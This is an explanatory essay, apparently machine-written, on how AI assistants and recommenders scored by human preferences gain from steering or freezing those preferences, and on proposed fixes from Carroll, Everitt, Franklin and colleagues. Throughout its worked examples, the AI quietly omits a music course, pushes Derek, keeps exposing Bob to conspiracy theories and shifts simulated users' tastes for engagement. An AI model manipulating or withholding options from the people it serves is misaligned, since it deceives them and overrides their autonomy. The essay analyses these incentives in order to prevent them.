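| What the assistant predicts | 43 | 39 |
| The true expected score | 35 | 39 |

The assistant lists the course because its forecast is 8 points too high.

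The result that TI-ignoring agents have no reason to influence their reward function requires the function to be private, so it doesn't apply to people. This repair makes a person's preferences private within the AI's plan, where the student's later preferences have no effect on anything. It also removes the gain from raising Charlie's target for drinking water, since in the plan he drinks one unit a day whatever his target is. But the assistant still pushes Derek, because his present preferences give poetry 10 points per step however he comes to feel about it.

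The repair also has to be combined with re-reading the person's preferences. With a permanent snapshot, an assistant that handles enrolment would keep signing a student up for law classes after they had switched to music, and would predict every week that they would attend happily.

Such a system would be difficult to train. Everitt and colleagues note that TI-ignoring agents optimise a hypothetical objective, which may further constrain how developers train them. A system that learns from experience learns what actually follows its actions. If earlier students gave up law after the music course, the training data will include that change, and even Q-learning, which ignores interruptions to its own actions, would learn it as a fact about its environment. The designer might have to train the assistant on simulated students whose preferences never change.

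Deliberately wrong predictions also lead to bad advice. Suppose the law school gives a discount for paying the year's fees in advance. The discount is worth 2 points, and a student who pays early and then leaves loses 12. With a 25% chance of leaving, the expected loss is 3 points, which is more than the discount is worth, so a good adviser would recommend against paying early. The assistant expects the student to stay, so it recommends paying early. This advice makes leaving more expensive, even though the assistant had no reason to keep the student in law.

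The assistant can't account for the value of changes the person wants either. Alice asked for help to live more healthily, and cooking lessons might teach her to like vegetables. An assistant that plans as if her tastes will never change counts the cost of the lessons but not this benefit. If it also holds her beliefs fixed, it expects her to keep taking her supplement whatever she hears about the clinical trial, so it has no incentive to hide the result or to tell her. Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason for having an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

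### Looking less far ahead

An assistant that looks only 15 weeks ahead expects 15 points if the student takes the course and 14 if it blocks the course, so it allows the course. This repair is easy to apply because the designer doesn't have to model the student's mind or train the assistant to make false predictions.

But the 20-week threshold applies only to this course and this way of blocking it. With the same scores for law and music, blocking pays when

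$$H > \frac{b+c}{0.8\,p}$$

where, as before, $b$ is the value of the experience, $c$ the cost of blocking it and $p$ the chance that it changes the student.

| Value of the course today | Cost of blocking | Chance of a switch | Blocking pays beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 25% | 20 weeks |
| 3 | 0 | 25% | 15 weeks |
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 5 weeks |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 2.5 weeks |
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 0 weeks |

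Blocking the course can have no downside if the assistant does it by leaving the course off a list. If the student also expects to get nothing out of the course, the assistant gains by omitting it at any horizon long enough to include a week of music. A horizon reliably removes that gain only if it ends before the change in preferences can affect what the student does. For example, if the course takes four weeks to change anyone's preferences, an assistant that looks three weeks ahead predicts no loss from including it.

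A 15-week horizon also leaves the assistant other ways to keep the student in law. One is to argue with a student who has already switched, which is worthwhile if more than five weeks remain. An assistant with a permanent snapshot would therefore let the student take the course and then try to talk them out of what they had learned to love.

A short horizon makes the assistant's long-term advice worse. Suppose an internship loses the student 5 points now but adds 0.25 points to every later week. Over 40 weeks it gains 5 points overall, but over 15 weeks it loses 1.25, so the assistant advises against it. Blocking the course also involves a loss now and a gain in every later week, and both options break even at 20 weeks. Any horizon long enough to make the assistant recommend the internship therefore also makes it block the course.

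A short horizon still rewards quick forms of influence such as clickbait, but it rules out some slower ones. As Carroll and colleagues note, an AI can't learn a ten-step strategy in training if it looks only five steps ahead.

Changing the horizon can also have erratic effects. In one constructed example, influence earns 1 point at every step, while inaction earns almost nothing at the first step and then alternates between 2 points and 0. Influence is best at every odd horizon, and inaction is best at every even one. They don't expect real systems to behave like this, but the example shows that shortening the horizon by a step can create an incentive to influence as well as remove one. They add that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly myopic, looking only one step ahead.

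### Letting today's preferences score the change

None of these repairs lets the student say they would be glad to change. To make that possible, Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions evaluate transitions from one reward function to another. They cite earlier work on meta-preferences, including David George's 2001 book *Preference Pollution*.

In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds of preference. Meta-preferences are about which preferences to have, as when people wish they didn't have racist or sexist instincts. Preference-change preferences are about how preferences form. A student might be happy to become a musician by taking a course, but furious to learn that an assistant had caused it by covertly playing the right songs at the right moments. The paper cites the argument that subliminal methods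 interfere with people's autonomy, because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences.

To include both kinds, a designer could add a second term to the objective:

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \left[ R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + M_{\theta_0}(\theta_t, a_t, \theta_{t+1}) \right]$$

$M_{\theta_0}$ is the score today's person gives to the change from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$ when the AI takes action $a_t$. It is zero if $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t$.

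Suppose the law student gives $e$ points to becoming a musician through the course. A switch then loses $e$ points fewer than before, and blocking pays only when

$$p\,[V_0(\theta_0) - V_0(\theta_1) - e] > b + c$$

Over 40 weeks the condition is $0.25\,(32 - e) > 4$, so blocking stops paying once $e$ reaches 16. The value needed rises with the horizon:

| Weeks to go | Value of $e$ needed to stop blocking |
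|---|---|
| 20 | 0 |
| 40 | 16 |
| 100 | 64 |
| 200 | 144 |

Sixteen points is as much as the student gets from 16 weeks of law. A student who merely likes the idea of growing might give the change 5 points, and the assistant would still block the course, because $0.25 \times 27 = 6.75$ is more than 4. The objective counts the preference for law every week but the endorsement only once, so over a long enough horizon even a mild preference for law outweighs any fixed endorsement, however strong. Franklin and colleagues warn against the opposite error, letting a weak meta-preference automatically override a strong first-order preference, meaning one about things other than preferences.

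Derek's case has the same problem. If he wants to write only for as long as he loves it, he can now assign a one-time score of −200 to becoming someone who hates poetry. Ten steps of poetry earn 100 points, so the assistant leaves him alone, but 21 steps earn 210, so it pushes him again. The designer could apply the penalty at every step that Derek spends hating poetry, but would have to know that Derek meant this.

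### Gaining from endorsed changes

The new term makes the score depend on the person's later preferences again, which breaks the assumption that the reward function scores only states. The AI can now raise the score by changing those preferences in ways the person endorses today.

With 40 weeks to go, a switch to music changes the law student's score by $e - 32$.

| Value of $e$ | Effect of a switch on the score | What the assistant gains from |
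|---|---|---|
| 0 | −32 | Blocking the course |
| 20 | −12 | Allowing the course but making a switch less likely |
| 32 | 0 | Neither encouraging nor discouraging a switch |
| 40 | +8 | Making a switch more likely |

An assistant with $e = 20$ would list the course but then emphasize how few musicians make a living. With $e = 40$, raising the chance of a switch from 25% to 75% adds 4 points, so the assistant has a reason to promote music. It is indifferent only at $e = 32$, and that threshold depends on how many weeks remain.

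A poorly designed term could also pay the AI for the same change more than once. Suppose a change from law to music scores 40 and a change back scores nothing. An assistant with enough influence could move the student to music, back to law and to music again, and collect 40 points each time. The designer can prevent this by giving each preference state a value $\Phi$ and scoring only the difference:

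$$M_{\theta_0} = \Phi(\theta_{t+1}) - \Phi(\theta_t)$$

A round trip then adds nothing to the score. But the formula no longer includes $a_t$, so an open conversation and a covert campaign score the same if they lead to the same preferences. The designer could subtract points for manipulative methods, and a round trip would still never score above zero as long as no method added points. Someone would still have to teach the AI to recognise manipulation.

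### Meta-preferences as limits

*Constructive Alignment* uses meta-preferences to limit what an AI may do and leaves them out of the score. The AI maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, but only among policies that meet certain conditions. A designer could put the same limits on a current-preference objective. The AI would then have no reason to seek out endorsed changes, because endorsement would not raise its score.

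The paper proposes five limits. Suppose the law student's assistant omits the music course from the list of electives.

| Limit | What it requires | Does the omission break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little conflict between a person's wants, goals, identity and values | No |
| Reflective endorsement | Little dissatisfaction with the outcome, judged by the person's final preferences | No, if the student still prefers law |
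| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to how they would develop under a baseline policy | Depends on the baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind the person's preferences don't grow | No |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The AI keeps the person's options open when it is unsure what they want | Probably |

The limit on inner coherence could even favour the omission, because a student who discovers music may spend months torn between two careers, and the paper's measure adds up such conflict over the whole period. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as re-reading, because a student who never changed will approve of having stayed in law. It also no longer uses today's preferences as the standard. Epistemic integrity rules out lying about music careers but allows silence, since silence doesn't make an existing mistake worse.

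Bounded influence could prevent freezing, but only with a suitable baseline. The limit applies to the distance between the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy $\pi$ and under the baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

This distance may not exceed a maximum at any step, and its total over all steps may not exceed a budget. In the student's case, 0 stands for preferring law and 1 for preferring music. If the student would have found the course under the baseline, their expected preference afterwards is 0.25, compared with 0 under the omission. A maximum distance of 0.2 would therefore forbid the omission. But if the student would never have heard of the course under the baseline, listing it creates the same distance of 0.25, so the limit forbids listing it.

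*Constructive Alignment* recognises that the right baseline depends on the context, and suggests comparing an educational system with a human tutor. Comparing it with a tutor who lists every elective would give the right result here, but the student's protection would then depend on the designer's idea of a good tutor, whatever the student preferred. The limit also compares averages, so a policy equally likely to push someone to either political extreme could pass it. The paper concedes that a baseline without intervention is not enough for people whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination.

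### Finding out how people want to change

*Constructive Alignment* calls its limits meta-preferences, but they were chosen without asking the people they are meant to protect. The paper presents them as one possible set and leaves the tolerances and the measures of distance open. Some people may not share these meta-preferences. For example, a student who went to university to have their convictions shaken might welcome a year of inner conflict.

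*Moral Change or Noise?* leaves more of the choice to the user, suggesting that an AI be aligned with the preference the user considers ideal. Franklin and colleagues expect this to increase trust in the AI's decisions. They object to defining an ideal preference for everyone, such as the one a person would have with full information, time to reflect and no pressure, because these requirements are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments, and a definition based on calm reflection would overrule them.

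Even someone with clear meta-preferences may not be able to put a number on them. A designer could ask the law student how many weeks of law they would give up to become someone who loves music, or how many points out of 100 they would give to that change. *Constructive Alignment* cites research showing that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. The student might give 10 points in one format and 20 in another. With 40 weeks to go, the assistant would block the course in the first case and allow it in the second.

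The student's answer is also a snapshot. A student from a family of lawyers may believe today that leaving the profession would be a disgrace, and give −16 to becoming a musician. Over $H$ weeks, the expected loss from the course is then

$$0.25\,(0.8H + 16) = 0.2H + 4$$

This is more than 4 at any horizon, so the assistant blocks the course even in the student's last week. The course might have led the student to question the family's view, but the assistant would keep applying that view for as long as the student held it.

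## Scoring by preferences other than today's

A designer can replace the current-preference objective instead of repairing it. The new standard has to remove the AI's reward for freezing a person's preferences without restoring the real-time objective's reward for steering them.

### Preferences as evidence

One option is to assume that the person has a fixed underlying preference, and to treat what they say and do as evidence about it. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a version called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In it, a person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows it, so the robot has to infer it from the person's behaviour. Everitt and colleagues call the general approach direct learning.

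A change of mind is then useful information. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the law student has been better suited to music all along. In that case, a week of music scores 1 point by their underlying preference and a week of law scores 0.2, and taking the music course would reveal this. The course is still worth 3 points, blocking it still loses 1 point, and 40 weeks remain.

| Role of today's preference for law | Allow the course | Block the course |
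|---|---|---|
| It is the standard | 35 | 39 |
| It is evidence about the standard | 43 | 31 |

In the second row, every student who takes the course ends up in the career that suits them, scoring 3 + 40 = 43 points. If the assistant blocks the course, the student has a 25% chance of spending 40 weeks in the wrong career and earning 8 points there instead of 40.

The AI also gains nothing by steering the person if it has an accurate model of them. It can't change the underlying preference, so it can't raise its score by making that preference easier to satisfy, and it learns nothing from coaxing the student into praising a piece of music.

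But the AI's conclusions depend on its designer's assumptions about how statements relate to preferences. Suppose the AI initially assigns equal probability to the student preferring law and preferring music. The student says four times that they prefer law, then takes the course and says they prefer music.

| Assumed reliability of statements before the course | Assumed reliability afterwards | Resulting probability that the student really prefers music |
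|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1.5% |
| 55% | 90% | 80% |

Under the first assumption, the AI treats the latest statement as noise and expects a student who acts on it to waste the remaining weeks. It therefore has much the same reason to block the course as an AI that scores by today's preferences. Under the second, it supports the switch, even though the student has said exactly the same things.

A poor model can also bring back the incentive to steer. Suppose an AI treats Bob's latest statement about conspiracy theories as 90% reliable, regardless of how he came to make it. If it converts him, he will say he wants more exposure, and each further exposure will then have an expected score of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. A consistent reasoner would discount a statement it had caused, but this AI doesn't, so it gains from converting him.

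Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could find a person's "true" reward function, even if there is one. Designers would need either a model that explains away every bias and every apparent change in the person's feedback, or a way to put the person in a state where their feedback is unbiased. The philosopher Roderick Firth thought that an ideal observer would have to be omniscient. Carroll and colleagues do prove that any objective for changing preferences can be rewritten as one fixed reward function, if that function can depend on the whole history. But the proof doesn't help designers choose the objective, because they have to choose it before they can rewrite it.

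The assumption of a fixed underlying preference may also be false. Someone who becomes a parent and starts to care less about their career may have changed, without having been wrong about themselves before. A model that assumes fixed preferences has to count either their earlier statements or their later ones as mistakes.

### Learning that the AI cannot influence

The AI that converts Bob gains because its actions affect what it learns about his preferences. According to *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues (2020) rule this out by requiring that an agent's actions can't influence how it learns its reward function. They propose a reward function that depends on what would have happened if the agent had not acted.

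In Bob's case, the AI would use what he would have said without any exposure. He would have given exposure a score of −100, and converting him can't change that, so the AI gains nothing from converting him. This works even if the AI badly overrates the reliability of his statements.

The law student is harder to protect. Suppose the assistant scores the future by what the student would have said if it had done nothing, and that the student would have gone on preferring law. Blocking the course doesn't change this standard, but the assistant still has a reason to block it, because a student who comes to love music studies less law, which lowers the score.

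The assistant also never observes what the student would have said if it had not acted. It has to estimate this, because the student's actual statements may reflect its influence.

### The preferences a person would have had anyway

A related approach is to score each step by the preferences the person would have had by then if the AI had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues write this objective as

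$$U_{NS} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{noop})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

If the person might have developed in several ways, the objective averages over them, weighted by probability. It accounts for ordinary drift because it uses the preferences the person would have come to hold anyway.

Suppose the law student would have found the music course without help, and so had a 25% chance of coming to prefer music. A week of law then scores 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8, and a week of music scores 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.4. A switch to music now loses 0.4 points a week instead of 0.8. If the student would enjoy the course equally either way, blocking it gives a higher score only when more than 40 weeks remain, compared with 20 under the current-preference objective.

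The assistant therefore has less incentive to freeze the student's preferences, but it still has some. Averaging scores a student who has become a musician mostly by the preferences of students who haven't. If the student would never have heard of the course without the assistant, their natural preferences are the ones they have today, so the assistant has as much reason as before to leave the course off the list.

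If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the result depends on how often the AI makes a new plan. He would recover after one step if the AI did nothing, so the AI scores the present step by his converted preferences and later steps by his unconverted ones. Its best plan is to expose him one last time, for 100 points, and then stop. If it follows this plan, he recovers. But if it makes a new plan at every step, he is still converted each time, so it always chooses one more exposure and never stops.

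This objective also gives no credit for growth that only the AI makes possible. If a good maths tutor helps a pupil come to enjoy algebra, the objective still scores every later hour of algebra by the preferences the pupil would have had without the tutor.

### A simulated recommender

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used natural preferences to train a recommender. They simulated the users because nobody can observe real users' preferences directly.

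Each simulated user's taste is a direction on a circle, and items closer to it are worth more to the user. At every step, the recommender offers a selection of items and the user picks one, with some randomness. The user's taste then drifts towards tastes that are easier to satisfy with the items they expect to see, a pattern taken from an economic model of how people choose their preferences. All users start with tastes near 130 degrees. Users with tastes in two other parts of the circle choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting users' tastes there.

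Ideally, a user's natural taste would be the one they would develop if they could see and take in all the content. Nobody can collect data on that, so the researchers instead used the taste a user would develop if a recommender offered them items at random.

Their training objective adds three scores for each item $x_t$ that the user picks:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, x_t \cdot u_t + x_t \cdot u_0 + x_t \cdot u_t^{random} \,\right]$$

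Here $u_t$ is the user's taste at the time, $u_0$ is their initial taste, and $u_t^{random}$ is their natural taste. The objective gives equal weight to real-time, current-preference and natural scoring. The researchers trained some recommenders with this objective and others with only its first term, looking either one step or many steps ahead.

| Recommender | Score by tastes at the time | Score by initial tastes | Score by natural tastes |
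|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, first term only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Many steps ahead, first term only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, all three terms | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Many steps ahead, all three terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

With the first term only, the recommender that looked many steps ahead got the most engagement. It did so by moving users' tastes away from where they started and concentrating them in one part of the circle. With the random recommender, users' tastes stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

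Adding the other two terms kept users closer to their initial and natural tastes. It also reduced the far-sighted recommender's engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. The higher scores in the last two columns are weak evidence that the method protects users, because the recommender was trained to raise those scores. The plots of users' tastes are better evidence, and they also show smaller shifts.

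These results don't show what natural preferences would achieve alone. The far-sighted recommender with all three terms scored highest when judged by users' initial tastes, higher even than when judged by their tastes at the time. Some of the protection may therefore come from the current-preference term, and the researchers warn that a system trained only to stay close to initial tastes would act to keep users from changing.

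A real company wouldn't know how its users' tastes change, so the researchers also trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of offers and choices and used it in place of the users. A far-sighted recommender trained on this model with all three terms scored a total of 15.52 by the users' true tastes, close to the 16.05 it scored when trained on the users themselves.

The model was less accurate about the recommender trained on engagement alone, estimating a total of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked that recommender below the other, but a company relying on the estimate would have been badly misled about how much its system was changing people. The method also has to assume how users' choices depend on their tastes, a weakness it shares with treating preferences as evidence. And the researchers deliberately built a world in which manipulation increases engagement,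 so the results don't show how often it would do so with real users.

### Cutting the path through the person

Natural scoring leaves the law student's assistant with a reason to block the course, because the student's later preferences still affect what the student does. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* excludes this effect as well. It divides the world into ordinary parts and "delicate" ones, such as people's preferences. A part is delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy for an AI to do harm by deliberately influencing it. The AI then counts only the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate parts.

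To score an action $a$, the AI first predicts how the delicate parts $Z$ would develop after some default action $\bar{a}$. It then calculates the total reward as if it had taken action $a$ but $Z$ had developed in that default way:

$$U(a) = \text{total reward under } a, \text{ with } Z = Z_{\bar{a}}$$

Suppose the default is to do nothing, in which case the student would find the course. In the assistant's plan, the student has a 25% chance of becoming a musician whether or not the assistant blocks the course. If each week is scored by the preferences the student has in the plan, allowing the course scores 3 + 40 = 43 and blocking it scores 40 − 1 = 39. Allowing the course scores 4 points higher at any horizon.

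If the student would never have found the course, they go on preferring law in the plan. The assistant lists the course because the student would enjoy it, which makes the score 43 instead of 40. But the assistant doesn't consider what music might come to mean to the student, so the score would still be 43 even if a week of music would eventually be worth 5 points to them.

The paper suggests three ways to predict how $Z$ would develop. The designer can simulate a trusted default policy, write a rule for how preferences usually drift, or assume they stay as they are now. The third is the repair in which the assistant plans as if the student will never change. The first two allow for change, but only as the student would have changed anyway.

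In one example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. The agent gets 10 points for taking the short path and 1 for taking the long one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A path-specific agent plans as if the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short path, because it bases each new plan on the actual situation. It has no reason to help the person out of the river, just as an assistant of this kind has no reason to undo a change it caused by accident.

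Such accidents can be common. The paper tested path-specific training in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users became more interested in whatever the recommender showed them. The training removes the recommender's incentive to change users' preferences. It slowed the drift in those preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed people the same topics.

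The prediction of how $Z$ would have developed is also hard to check. According to the paper, experiments can't measure what the method requires when effects last more than one step. The student either has or hasn't talked to the assistant, and nobody can observe how the same student would have developed in the other case. Designers need a simulation or strong assumptions instead.

### Acting only when every version agrees

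The objectives so far each choose some preferences to serve. Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that gives every version of the person a veto. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the total score that a policy $\pi$ can be expected to earn if the preference state $\theta$ judges every step. The policy is "unambiguously desirable" if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{noop})$$

for every preference state that the person could reach under some policy of the AI. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. The rule never compares one version's points with another's, and it doesn't need to predict which version the person would have become, except to work out what follows from inaction.

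If the law student would find the course without help, the rule prevents the assistant from blocking it. Blocking scores 39 and inaction 35 by the law student's preferences. The musician gives 1 point to a week of music and 0.2 to a week of law, so blocking scores 7 and inaction 19 by the musician's preferences. The musician therefore vetoes blocking, even though the student may never become that musician.

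If the student wouldn't otherwise find the course, the law student can veto telling them about it. With 40 weeks to go, listing the course scores 35 by the law student's preferences, while saying nothing scores 40. The assistant may list it only if 15 weeks or fewer remain. The rule that stops the assistant from taking opportunities away can also stop it from offering them.

The number of vetoes grows with the AI's power to influence people. An AI that could turn the student into a monk or a gambler would need the approval of the monk and the gambler too. Carroll and colleagues concede that inaction may often be the only policy that passes. They suggest that designers in such settings should consider whether to build the system at all.

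### The alternatives compared

The table shows the best plan in each of Carroll and colleagues' cases when the AI plans once at the start. "Natural evolution required", another of their proposals, has the AI maximise the real-time objective, but only among policies that let the person's preferences develop as they would have without the AI.

| Case | Today's preferences | Natural preferences | Natural evolution required | Every version agrees |
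|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, not yet converted | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Bob, already converted | Keeps exposing him | Exposes him once, then stops | Lets him recover | Lets him recover |
| Derek, who wants to be a poet | Pushes him | Pushes him | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| The trusting news reader | Serves clickbait | Serves clickbait | Serves news | Serves news |
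| Diana, tired on the couch | Leaves her alone | Leaves her alone | Leaves her alone | Leaves her alone |
| Charlie, who drinks too little water | Raises his target | Raises his target | Leaves him alone | Raises his target |

Scoring by natural preferences changes the result only for the converted Bob. In the other cases the person wouldn't have changed without the AI, so their natural preferences are the same as today's. Requiring preferences to evolve naturally avoids all the obviously bad results, but mostly by making the AI do nothing.

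Charlie's case shows that unanimity doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Every version of him wants at least two units of water a day, so each would rather he drank two than one. The versions that the AI could make anxious don't object to the anxiety, because it lowers their scores for every outcome equally, including the one where the AI does nothing.

The table has no column for treating preferences as evidence because the results depend on which version of the person the AI considers the true one. For example, it nudges Diana off the couch if it concludes that her energetic self is the real one, and pushes Derek into a life he will hate if it concludes that his ambitious self is.

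### Bob and Diana

Tired Diana and unconverted Bob get the same result in every column. No rule based only on preferences and how they change could treat them differently. Both cases have one state of the world, two actions and two preference states. The AI's actions move Bob and Diana between those states in the same way, and the two of them give the same scores. Anyone who thinks the AI should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana has to conclude that every such rule gets at least one of them wrong.

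A designer could use one objective for conspiracy theories and another for exercise. Carroll and colleagues rule this out by imagining a single environment that starts at random as either Bob's case or Diana's. Many real systems are more like this combined environment. A social media feed can influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics, and it would be very hard to write one objective that handles all of them acceptably.

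A critic could deny that the AI should nudge Diana. She has said that she doesn't want it to, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that overruling her may be paternalistic. A critic who would leave both people alone can accept any of the columns here. But to defeat the argument, the critic would have to show that no two cases have the same numbers and opposite verdicts.

A stronger objection is that the model leaves out too much, such as whether the person can still question the change and reverse it. If the model included such facts, the two cases would no longer be identical. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on these omissions. They reply that finding out everything relevant from people and including it would be very hard, and that existing methods could plausibly learn the same numbers for both cases. Even perfectly accurate reward functions could match,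 because one of Bob's points need not be worth the same as one of Diana's.

Adding the missing facts also helps only if the objective gives them the right weight. A designer could record whether a person can still tell the AI to stop, and allow only changes that preserve that ability. That rule would distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, but the designer's reasons for choosing it would not appear in either person's scores.
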